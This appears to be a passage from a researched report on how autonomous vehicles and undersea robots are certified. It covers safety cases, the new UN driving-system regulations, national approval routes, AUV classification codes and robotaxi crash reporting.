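A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car avoids pedestrians who step into its path". The developer supports the claim with evidence, which might be the results of 3,000 tests. The developer also gives an argument for why those results support the claim, for example that the tests cover the encounters that happen in the city and use the same software as the cars in service. The developer must also state its assumptions, such as how fast people walk.

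A claim about a whole vehicle is too broad to test directly, so in a safety case the developer breaks it into narrower claims until each one has evidence. Without the argument connecting these claims, a reviewer would have test reports but no easy way to tell what was missing. Safety cases are older than driverless cars, and Britain began to require them from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

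### A sample case and its weak points

Suppose a company wants to run 50 driverless cars in a city-centre district, on streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night and in rain up to 7.6 mm/h. Its main claim is that the cars will injure people no more often per mile than human drivers do. It supports this with five narrower claims, shown here with invented evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | A reviewer's objection |
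|---|---|---|---|
| The cars stay within their ODD | 400 track tests at the area boundary and the rain limit | Measuring rainfall is enough to detect dangerous weather | A street can stay flooded after the rain stops |
| The cars avoid people who step into the road | 3,000 simulated and track tests without a collision | Test pedestrians behave like local ones | The number of tests is too small for the number of encounters |
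| A car with a fault stops safely | Tests with each sensor and computer disabled in turn | Faults occur one at a time | Heavy rain can degrade the cameras and radar together |
| Remote staff can free a stopped car within two minutes | Six months of call records | Few cars need help at once | A power cut could stop most of the fleet |
| The driving record supports the main claim | 1.2 million driverless miles without an injury | All the miles came from equivalent software | The company retrained the detector after 900,000 miles |

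The pedestrian tests are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. With no collisions in 3,000 tests, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision is 0.1% per encounter. If each of the 50 cars has ten such encounters a day, the results are consistent with a collision every two days. If the company replies that its test encounters are much harder than typical ones, the reviewer should ask how often each kind happens in the district.

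The driving record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, according to the RAND figures in the previous section. The company's 1.2 million miles show only that its rate is below 250 per 100 million. If the reviewer counts only the 300,000 miles driven since the detector was last trained, that upper limit rises to 1,000.

A reviewer also has to look for claims the company left out, which are the hardest gaps to find because nothing in the document points to them. For example, all five claims could be true, and the cars could still injure passengers by braking so hard that other drivers hit them from behind.

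The company can respond by collecting more evidence or by requesting a more limited deployment. It could start with ten cars, which would cut the expected number of collisions by 80% even though the risk per encounter stayed the same. It could also exclude rain until it has better evidence about flooded streets.

### UL 4600 and independent assessment

Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-standards organisation, first published UL 4600 in 2020 to help developers and reviewers find such gaps. Philip Koopman, the researcher who estimated the fatality rate of unimpaired drivers, led the drafting. The standard lists subjects that an autonomous vehicle's safety case should address, including maintenance, sensor failures and the behaviour of people nearby. It also lists common mistakes. It does not prescribe tests or set an acceptable crash rate, so two vehicles can both conform even though one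 is considerably more dangerous than the other.

UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment, because people who have spent years building a car tend to look for evidence that it works. Some assessors are more independent than others. An assessor from another department of the company still works for the developer, and an outside firm may want the developer's next contract. A government assessor has less reason to please the developer but may know less about the technology.

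Under the standard, developers also choose safety performance indicators, measurements that show during operation whether a claim still holds. The sample company could count how many cars request help at once. The European Commission tested two possible indicators on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These are good scores, but crashes are so rare that most warnings would still be false alarms. Such indicators are more useful for tracking a fleet over time than for judging a single event.

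### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a matching UN Regulation, No. 185. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that carmakers in Canada, China, the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States supported the framework. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the framework applies to systems at Level 3 and above. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the global regulation took about ten years to draft and does not set one performance figure for all vehicles.

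The manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers the driving system from design through operation, and auditors must check it. An audit can expose problems that a vehicle test would miss, although it cannot show how well a car drives. For example, an auditor at Uber in 2017 might have found the company's weak supervision of safety drivers before the Tempe crash.

The manufacturer must then test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. It must also show that each test environment is credible, meaning close enough to reality for the claim it supports. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would have manufacturers choose test users who resemble their expected customers, not only engineers. If the system helps cause a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and show before approval how it has addressed that cause.

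All this evidence goes into a safety case, which the authority reviews and checks with its own confirmatory tests. According to the draft guidance, the assessor can choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and can run some of them in simulation. Because the assessor chooses the scenarios, the manufacturer cannot prepare for a published list.

Such checks catch bad systems more easily than moderately flawed ones. A car that fails 2% of all the scenarios an assessor might choose has a 36% chance of passing all 50 in a random sample, and about a 5% chance of passing all 150 in a larger one. An assessor who has read the safety case closely can do better than random choice by picking scenarios that test its weakest assumptions.

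After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report safety events. Each car also needs a recorder that stores safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Trade groups for carmakers and suppliers told the drafters that sudden deceleration is a poor trigger for recording in heavy vehicles, because it is an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive for storing data over several months.

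### The competent and careful human driver

Regulation 185, as quoted in *Automated Vehicles* (2026) from Britain's Department for Transport, requires a driving system to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than one based on average drivers, but the regulation leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows a manufacturer to compare its system with a model of a driver, assess the system's driving behaviour, or combine several methods, without ranking these options.

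The choice of driver model can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a child steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s, and the car can brake at 7 m/s². A modelled driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops in 24.5 metres and just misses the child. One who reacts in 1.2 seconds hits the child at 9 m/s. A driving system that also hits the child at 9 m/s is therefore as safe as a careful driver if the model assumes 1.2 seconds, but clearly worse if it assumes 0.75. Both reaction times are plausible, so an authority should ask why one was chosen and check how the results change with a different one.

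Britain and the Netherlands are considering methods that assess how a vehicle drives. The British agency that runs driving tests has helped to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a standard for lane-keeping systems based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Examiners can recognise poor lane discipline or late braking, but they learn less about rare failures. A neural network may drive well for an hour in daylight and still miss a pedestrian in fog, whom a person who drove equally well would usually recognise.

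### What the rules leave to judgement

The drafters wrote a guidance document to help authorities apply the rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs lists a version submitted to the forum's November 2026 session, nearly five months after the vote. The guidance explains the rules without adding obligations, so assessors must still settle the difficult questions themselves.

The rules require "sufficient" tests of the car's fallback response, which leaves open how much testing is enough. In April, the European Commission proposed guidance that encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they choose and how many. It also removed earlier references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Manufacturers gain flexibility, but an authority that wants more tests can no longer cite an agreed calculation.

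Another issue is coverage, meaning how much of the possible driving the tests represent. The Commission suggested considering the operating environment, the car's skills, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, though according to a footnote, none of these can establish coverage by itself. The drafters also discussed who counts as a road user. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Sentient Futures, an organisation that took part in the talks, wanted the definition to include animals, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

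In September, after the vote, British officials listed requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. In a paper on remote support, they raised the possibility of rules for what a car must do when help does not arrive. Such rules would have been relevant in the 2025 San Francisco power cut.

In an end-to-end system, a single AI model performs the whole driving task. Japan warned in a paper that engineers may have trouble reproducing such a system's decisions or finding the cause of an accident. This could undermine the root-cause analysis that the rules expect after a collision during testing. The manufacturer might retrain the model until it passes the same scenario without learning why it failed.

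The Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI, covering data, model development and changes, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. Something like this is needed when updates are frequent, since a full approval every two months would be impractical. But a company can follow a sound process and still release an update that makes its detector worse, so the audit would need to be backed by tests comparing the old and new versions.

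### When the rules take effect

The two regulations belong to different international agreements, which bind countries in different ways.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Main parties | The EU, Britain, Japan and others | Also includes the United States, Canada and China |
| How it works | One country grants type approval and others recognise it | Each country fits the rules into its own system |
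| Effective date | About 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object | Established by the June 2026 vote, but binding on manufacturers only where a country adopts it |

UN News reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month. However, the formal notice for Regulation 185 (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. If adopted, the regulation will bind every party to the 1958 agreement except those that have objected or declared that they will not apply it from that date.

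Mutual recognition saves a manufacturer from repeating the process in every country, but the other countries then depend on the authority that grants the approval. Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence also applied to countries that merely receive an approval, and Britain answered that they applied only to the granting authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A weak review in one country could therefore put a poorly tested car on another country's roads.

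Some countries apply the framework in their own way. China told the drafters about a national regulation that follows the global text but adds more detailed provisions. Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but does not issue type approvals.

### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. They do not need federal approval before selling a car, but NHTSA can test it afterwards and require a recall if it fails. This works well for brakes because the manufacturer and the government can run the same test and compare results. But the standards do not define how well an automated system must drive, so a company can add one to a conventional car without federal approval of its driving. A state may still require a permit, as California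 does.

A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals needs an exemption from the federal standards that assume a person will drive. Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi has neither, received one in July 2026. Federal law limits this kind of exemption to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period. Waymo's robotaxis, 3,791 of which were recalled in May 2026, do not need an exemption because they have ordinary controls.

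The cap limits exposure while evidence accumulates. If 2,500 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 125 million miles. At the average human rate, that would mean about 1.4 deaths. The fleet would need more than two years without a death to reach the 275 million miles that would show its rate was no higher than the human one. But the cap applies to vehicles, not miles, so a robotaxi driven all day counts the same as a car parked for most of it.

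An exemption is also limited evidence that a vehicle drives safely. NHTSA can consider how the vehicle drives and attach conditions, but it has no federal driving standard to measure the vehicle against. To explore how it might create one, the agency invited comments in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) on a framework that would "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of driving systems. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes the agency's study of how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs. Changing those standards would make vehicles without manual controls easier to sell, but it would not establish how well they must drive.

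In July 2026, NHTSA began consulting on an update to its voluntary guidance, which could include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and construction zones. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and the agency may extend it. Because manufacturers can ignore guidance, the consultation is modest progress towards a first federal performance standard for automated driving.

The UN vote puts some pressure on the United States, which under the 1998 agreement should begin a domestic process to adopt all or part of the global regulation, or explain in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). AAMVA (2026), which represents state vehicle administrators, supports the draft's focus on performance. MEMA (2026), a suppliers' association, cites a 2024 rule in which NHTSA took performance concepts from another global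 regulation, No. 20, but kept self-certification.

That precedent helps only partly, because the earlier regulation covers electric vehicles, whose batteries can be tested in a laboratory. Federal law requires safety standards to be objective, which normally means that different people applying the same test get the same result. But two competent reviewers could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions, so NHTSA could more easily require every manufacturer to have a safety case and report crashes than require the case to be convincing.

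### The European Union and Britain

The EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, when the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The regulation remains in force, and its latest consolidated version dates from March 2026. Under type approval, an authority examines the driving system before the vehicle goes on sale, whereas an American manufacturer certifies its own vehicle.

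Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a separate authorisation after type approval. The government decides at this stage whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. A regulator will monitor it afterwards, and the transport secretary must report on the fleet's performance every year. The government has yet to consult on the details of authorisation.

In June 2026, the Department for Transport proposed ten principles to guide these decisions, including obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and operating only within design limits. The Act allows a standard equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers, and the department proposed an equal one. In 2022, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission had considered two alternative standards, a driver who never causes an accident and a driver who is safer than average. When an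 earlier government asked the public, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard.

The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a fleet meets one, and collision figures become available only after the authorisation decision. The department's alternative assumes that if vehicles behave carefully and competently in assessment, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That assumption could fail, because a fleet could behave well in nearly every test and still share a rare, deadly fault.

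One of the draft principles is that vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. A fleet that greatly reduced passenger injuries but hit more cyclists could fail this principle even if total injuries fell.

### Fixed tests or a written argument

Supporters of prescriptive tests want every manufacturer to face the same conditions, so that anyone can compare the results and a small authority can apply the rules without many software experts. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane-keeping systems, includes a table of minimum following distances. At 60 km/h, a car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle ahead, according to Lexploria's copy of the text.

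The number is easy to check but does not change with road conditions. With the braking assumptions used earlier in this report, the RSS formula gives about 30 metres on a dry road at that speed and 43 metres on a wet one. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) sets out a formula of this type. Such a formula covers more situations than a table, but regulators still have to choose the braking rates. In Regulation 157, the standard for some conditions that the specific requirements do not cover is a competent and careful human driver.

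Manufacturers can also design for a known test. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. A developer of driving software could produce a similar gap between test and road performance without cheating, by training the system on the published scenarios until it handled them better than ordinary traffic.

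A safety case can cover far more, including maintenance, remote staff and hazards no regulator has thought of. But the applicant writes it, chooses much of the evidence and knows the system better than the reviewer. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, even though it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser had failed to challenge the work properly.

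Fixed tests and safety case reviews have different weaknesses, so authorities have good reason to use both. A short set of fixed tests could reject any car that cannot stop for a pedestrian in plain view, however persuasive its safety case. Reviewers could then spend their time on the assumptions that fixed tests do not check. The UN rules allow this through confirmatory testing, but the authority has to decide how many tests to run and how hard to make them. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

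Publishing more of each safety case would also help. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold security details and trade secrets, but not the main claims, the assumptions or the number of tests. With that information, an outside engineer could repeat the calculation for the 50 robotaxis and ask why 3,000 pedestrian tests were enough.

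## How undersea robots are certified

A European carmaker must get an authority's approval before selling a vehicle, but the owner of an AUV may first have to find out how the law classifies it, because most maritime rules apply to vessels and were written with crews in mind. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes this as an unsettled question in the United States. Whether an uncrewed craft counts as a vessel depends on its purpose, design and operation, among other things, and operators have few precedents.

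### Who can approve an AUV

Certifying an undersea robot may involve a flag state, a classification society or a navy. A flag state is the country that registers a ship and sets its legal requirements. A classification society is an independent body that writes technical rules for ships, checks designs against them and inspects ships in service. Flag states often authorise these societies to carry out official surveys. The builder or owner usually pays the society, which therefore faces some of the same commercial pressure as a private assessor of driverless cars. Navies can certify their own craft.

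An insurer can refuse to cover an AUV that has no certificate, or charge more to cover it, but cannot license the vehicle. Insurers publish little about their terms for AUVs, so it is hard to tell how often they do this. Owners still have duties after any of these bodies approves a vehicle. For example, the US Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations* gives port captains risk-based tools for overseeing uncrewed craft but leaves owners and operators responsible for following the navigation rules.

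In British defence, a registration committee decides whether a maritime autonomous system is a vessel or a piece of equipment, based on its physical attributes and intended use, according to the Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024). A vessel must follow the collision regulations, while the operator of equipment must protect other people at sea and may have to follow the same regulations near other ships. At the time of the guide, the ministry was still awaiting legal advice on whether a craft that no longer responds is a vessel or equipment under salvage law.

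### When nobody issues a certificate

A small research AUV may need no certificate. In British defence, the registrar can leave a system off the shipping register if the law does not require registration and the risk is low. A research organisation can also set its own rules. At the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, an internal operations centre and advisory board write the manual for uncrewed craft, and an executive board approves it (NOAA, 2025).

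The owner then accepts the risk of losing the vehicle, as NOC's Director did for Autosub3. But an owner cannot accept a risk on behalf of the crew of a passing fishing boat. Size is a rough guide to that risk. A 50-kilogram AUV moving at 1.5 m/s has about 56 joules of kinetic energy, while a 10-tonne one at 3 m/s has 45,000, or 800 times as much. The larger vehicle could damage a small boat, so the case for an outside check is much stronger. The ministry's criteria for judging risk include length, speed and displacement.

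### How the Unmanned Marine Systems Code works

Lloyd's Register, a classification society in London, was among the first to publish a code for uncrewed craft. Its *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017), a preliminary release, covers machines that work on or below the surface, except robots tethered to a ship.

The owner first writes a concept of operations, a statement of what the machine is for and where it will work. It gives the maximum depth, speed, sea state and endurance, and explains how the machine navigates and avoids collisions and how the crew will recover it after a failure. The owner also chooses a level of autonomy from 0, where a person makes every decision, to 6, where the machine completes its mission unsupervised. The surveyors judge the machine against this statement, so a certificate for surveys at 100 metres is not evidence that the same machine is safe at 400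 metres.

The Code is goal-based, which means that it sets out what the builder must achieve and leaves the method open. Its requirements become more specific in steps. For the connectors that carry cables through an AUV's hull, the steps are roughly these:

1. **Aim:** the whole system is safe, dependable, capable and resilient in foreseeable conditions.
2. **Goal:** the vehicle is buoyant and watertight enough to operate safely.
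3. **Functional objective:** water does not get in unintentionally.
4. **Performance requirement:** every opening in a watertight boundary has fittings that keep water out.
5. **Solution:** the builder chooses a method, such as connectors tested at a higher pressure than the vehicle will meet.

The builder can base the solution on the society's own rules, a national standard, or, where no suitable standard exists, a risk assessment. This suits new designs, which a fixed rule might forbid for no good reason. But two builders can propose tests of very different severity, and the surveyor has to decide whether each is enough.

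How much each of the machine's systems is checked depends on what would happen if it failed. A system needs high integrity if the consequences would be unacceptable, medium integrity if they would be acceptable with mitigation, and low integrity if they would be acceptable without it. A draft table in the Code lists the checks for each level.

| Check | High integrity | Medium integrity | Low integrity |
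|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Lloyd's Register appraises the plans | Lloyd's Register reviews the plans | The designer declares compliance |
| Major components | An independent inspection body confirms compliance | An independent quality department or third party confirms it | The manufacturer declares it |
| Trials | Tests against specified performance criteria | Tests in normal working conditions | Tests in normal working conditions |
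| In service | Periodic surveys | Periodic surveys | General examination |
| Modifications | Lloyd's Register approves the details | Lloyd's Register reviews the details | The owner records them for review |

On the pipeline AUV described earlier, the drop-weight release would probably need high integrity, while a spare camera would need only low integrity. The choice of level matters most in trials, because a medium-integrity thruster could pass in calm water even if it were too weak for the strongest current in the operating envelope.

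### Strong evidence on the hull, thin evidence on decisions

Engineers can test a hull well because they know the load in advance. At a depth of 500 metres, the water pressure is about 5 megapascals higher than at the surface, which puts a force of roughly 100 tonnes on a hatch half a metre wide. Engineers can reproduce that load in a pressure chamber and exceed it by a chosen margin. Surveyors can check power and recovery almost as directly, by running the batteries at full load and by cutting the supply to see whether the vehicle releases its drop weight and starts its locating beacon.

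The Code covers the decisions an AUV makes for itself in much less detail. Its part on autonomous control contains five performance requirements, compared with 33 in its chapter on electrical systems. The control system must carry out its programmed mission accurately, react to other vessels and changes around it, and let the operator override it within a reasonable time. If something goes wrong, it must enter a safe state and help the crew find the vehicle. It must also keep its link to the operator as far as practicable.

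None of the five specifies how far away an AUV must detect an obstacle or how often it may miss one. For example, a vehicle that travels at 1.5 m/s, takes four seconds to begin a turn and then needs another 10 metres to get clear must detect a wide obstacle at least 16 metres ahead. If its sonar detects a harbour wall at 50 metres but a fishing net only at 12, it could pass a trial against the wall and still become entangled in the net. Elsewhere, the Code requires navigation systems to identify "all navigation hazards, fixed or mobile", but no set of trials could demonstrate that a system does this.

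Baker and Balfour, who worked on certifying the navy's APAC24 boat, found the same weakness in practice. They write that the certificate mainly confirms that the vessel starts and stops on command, and does not cover stopping distances or the distance at which the vessel can positively identify another object. Many naval certifiers would therefore not accept it as significant evidence. These omissions are partly deliberate, since Lloyd's Register describes the Code as focusing on whether a system is "safe to operate", meaning its design, construction and maintenance. The Code also excludes operator training and the risks from cargo and mission equipment.

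The certificate can still provide useful information about software. Under the Code, a serious malfunction must trigger a high-integrity system that puts the vehicle into a safe state. Surveyors can test this system thoroughly because it resembles the backup in a Simplex design. The requirement is hardest to meet under an ice shelf.

### Herne, as of late 2026

The most ambitious underwater test of the Code is the certification of Herne, an extra-large AUV from the British defence company BAE Systems. BAE and the Canadian company Cellula Robotics demonstrated a first version in British waters in 2024, 11 months after starting the design. Lloyd's Register's *Trust in autonomy* (2026) describes how the society is certifying the current design. The society uses its existing rules for submersibles and diving systems for the detailed solutions that the Code leaves open. Herne would be the first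 uncrewed submersible classed under those rules.

This combination is sensible because the submersible rules cover what the Code leaves to the builder on matters such as the hull. The rules offer less help with Nautomate, the software that controls Herne. In April, Nautomate was still undergoing a separate software conformity assessment under the Code. RINA's *Herne XLAUV charts new certification course* explains that assessing the software is difficult because a submerged vehicle cannot use radar or cameras as a surface vessel does, and has to rely on sonar, inertial navigation and algorithms that interpret its surroundings.

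Herne had no publicly reported certificate by late October 2026. BAE Systems' product page, *Herne XLAUV*, describes the vehicle as "set to become" the first of its kind to be certified. In September 2025, BAE told ESD, a defence magazine, that it wanted a finished product for customers by the end of 2026. Dee's *BAE plans trials of updated Herne XLAUV* reports that the new version was due to enter the water in 2026 and begin trials in Canada in 2027. A customer who bought one as soon as it went on sale would therefore not have the results of those trials.

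The 2024 demonstration cannot fully replace them, because BAE has changed the structure from a central spine to a bolted aluminium frame. BAE has to repeat the structural checks, but experience with the software may carry over if the software and its sensors have stayed much the same.

The Royal Navy began asking companies about its planned Type 93 undersea vehicle on 12 October, and Herne is among the contenders. Shephard's *All eyes on Royal Navy's Type 93 market engagement* suggests that payloads may decide the contest. If so, the navy will need separate evidence about the payload, because the Code does not cover risks from mission equipment.

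Earlier certificates are a limited precedent for Herne. The first naval craft to receive one was BAE's own version of the Pacific 24 boat, according to Lloyd's Register's *First uncrewed naval vessel to achieve certification against LR's UMS Code*. In June 2026, PortNews' *Lloyd’s Register certifies ACUA, XOCEAN and Fugro uncrewed vessels* reported another for the minehunting vessel RNMB Hydra. Both vessels work on the surface, where operators can usually watch them and send commands.

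### Two British routes, one of which stops at the surface

The Workboat Code, which civilian operators in Britain can use for craft under 24 metres long, does not apply to any vessel that operates underwater, as Haynes Boone's *New Workboat Code includes remotely operated unmanned vessels for first time* explains. For surface craft, the code's third edition has an annex on remotely operated vessels with nobody aboard. Lloyd's Register became the first body authorised to certify vessels under the annex in 2025, and has since approved several survey craft. Since August 2024, surface craft under 2.5 metres have not needed this certificate if their owners meet set conditions, according to British Marine's *MCA issues MGN 702 (M) Amendment 1*.

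An AUV that counts as a vessel is more likely to need the other route, for technology that existing rules do not fully cover. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 664 (M+F) Amendment 1* (2023) describes this route. The applicant first gives the agency a description of the AUV's design, operating area and limits. A regulatory gap analysis then lists each rule that does not fit the machine, with a proposed alternative. For example, the collision regulations require a lookout by sight and hearing, which a submerged AUV cannot keep. Its owner might propose using sonar and surveying an area closed to fishing boats.

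The applicant also keeps a hazard log that links causes, hazards, accidents and controls. One entry might read:

| Cause | Hazard | Possible accident | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak in the battery housing | The AUV drops its weight and rises quickly | It hits a boat at the surface | Keep traffic out of the area and warn nearby ships |

In normal operation, the AUV could also listen for propellers before surfacing. If it leaks, it may not have time to wait, so the log has to include a control that works in an emergency.

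The agency and the applicant agree on an approval basis, which sets out the requirements, the tests and the pass criteria. The applicant then collects the evidence, and keeps manuals, training records and a process for managing changes once the vessel is in service. The amount of work depends on the risk. For small vessels, private certifying authorities can appraise the design and risk assessment, but they cannot certify the innovative parts. The agency can authorise a classification society to certify those parts for a specific project. Staff who advise the applicant must not take part in certifying the design.

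Applicants benefit from starting the certification process early. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 664 (M+F) Certification process for vessels using innovative technology* (2022), the version that this guidance replaced, warned that applicants who waited until the design was complete risked rejection, a redesign or restrictions on operation.

### The Naval Authority's staged path

The British military has its own certifier, the Naval Authority. Once the registration committee decides that a craft is a vessel, officials assign it a high, medium or low risk category. High-risk and medium-risk vessels need Naval Authority certification for their key hazards. The category can change, for instance when the vessel moves from trials to operations or begins to carry weapons.

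The Ministry of Defence expects its craft to become more autonomous and to work further from their operators, and it wants more evidence of safety at each stage. An AUV might begin under supervision near a support boat, then run programmed missions within acoustic range, and eventually work for days without contact. The ministry offers its chart of these stages as a "handrail" for judging how much evidence to provide, so a project team has to negotiate what each stage requires. Autosub3's engineers, by contrast, had a numerical limit on the risk of loss.

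The evidence must show that the vessel meets the intent of each rule at least as well as a conventional crewed one does. That comparison is easier for a patrol boat than for a small AUV, which may have no crewed counterpart. The wider rules are also unfinished. The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that work on regulating and classifying uncrewed surface vessels "continues" (Allison, 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*).

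### What developers report

Baker and Balfour give the most candid account of going through this process, although their vehicle, APAC24, is a surface boat. In a ship's safety argument, engineers show that the ship is safe to operate, and the navy shows that its crew will operate it safely. Because APAC24 had no crew aboard, the certifiers asked the engineers to cover the danger to passing boats as well. The engineers could provide an emergency stop, but they could not control where the navy sent the boat.

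Some precautions also worked against the project's purpose of keeping sailors out of danger. In one mode, procedures required one person aboard the boat to press the emergency stop and a second in case the first fell overboard or was hurt. The certifiers also wanted detailed evidence on cyber security, a subject in which few naval architects have any training.

Baker and Balfour would let experimental boats take more risks in controlled areas, since only the boat is likely to be lost. That is reasonable as long as the area is clear of other people. They would also use simulation to find out which demonstrations at sea are worth the cost. But some of their solutions would not work for an AUV. APAC24's automation switches off if the radio link fails, but a submerged AUV has no radio link for most of its mission, so a similar rule would end nearly every dive.

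BAE describes a smoother experience with Herne. The company says it considered certification from the start and that this influenced the vehicle's architecture and backup systems. This approach fits the Coastguard Agency's advice, but BAE has said little publicly about faults, test results or costs. A list of the design changes the surveyors requested would be more useful to other developers.

### International rules and ISO 20682

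The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships. In April 2026, Lloyd's Register expected the organisation to issue a non-mandatory version that year. The code covers surface ships, so it would not provide a certificate for a submerged AUV even if every country adopted it. The Ministry of Defence uses a different term for its own systems so that it can include submerged ones.

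ISO's *Autonomous underwater vehicles* (2026), published in February as ISO 20682, deals with the risk and reliability of AUVs. It covers sensors, communication devices and other parts that directly affect what ISO calls the vehicle's "digital mission". It does not cover the manufacture or operation of batteries and electric motors. It also excludes underwater gliders, which travel by changing their buoyancy, because their operators can modify only a narrow set of commands.

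The exclusion of batteries and motors is a serious limit for anyone who wants to know whether a vehicle will come back. A power failure may have caused the loss of Autosub2. Suppose the parts within the standard's scope have a 1% chance of causing a loss on a mission, and the battery and motor a 5% chance. If the failures are independent, the total risk is

1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95%.

Eliminating every fault within the standard's scope would reduce the risk only to 5%. The owner would need other rules for the power system, such as the electrical chapter of Lloyd's Register's Code, and would have to combine the two sets of results into one estimate for the vehicle.

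## What driverless service has shown since approval

AUV operators publish little about their faults and losses, so most public evidence since approval comes from robotaxis. In the United States, companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate, which is well below that of human drivers. But Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses and blocked an ambulance, and such failures seldom appear in crash statistics.

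### How crashes reach the regulator

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes on public roads if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was struck, an airbag went off, or a vehicle needed a tow. It must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. It must also report crashes with less damage if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

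A late, incomplete or false report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million in 2024 because its first reports on the San Francisco crash omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

The order does not require companies to report mileage, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies may also claim confidentiality for the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its ODD. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that these redactions can hide critical details. For example, if a company withholds the ODD field, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the car failed inside or outside its approved conditions.

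NHTSA's crash-reporting order also excludes near misses. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency declined to add them because of the extra work for companies. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it plans to turn it into a permanent rule. The June 2025 version stopped requiring reports of many minor bumps in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi, so a fall in the number of reports since then is weak evidence that the cars have improved.

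### How a software recall works

NHTSA can also learn of a problem from complaints and news reports. It usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, asking the manufacturer for data, and may then conduct a longer engineering analysis. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, even if the agency has not asked about it. The notice identifies the affected vehicles and describes the defect and the remedy.

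A robotaxi company usually fixes a recalled defect by sending new software to its cars remotely. Because the company owns the fleet, it can update every car without waiting for owners to respond. The cars often continue to carry passengers, and the company may install the update before it files the recall. In the flood recall, however, Waymo had no permanent fix, so it first restricted where its cars could drive.

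NHTSA does not normally test a recall's software update before the company installs it. A company's report that a recall is complete shows only that the cars have the new software.

### What Waymo reports

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with police-recorded crashes of human-driven cars on surface streets in the same areas. At the human rate, cars would have had about 1,024 crashes with an injury over that distance. Waymo's had about 183, or 82% fewer. If the human rate is exact, random variation in Waymo's crash count puts the reduction between roughly 79% and 85%.

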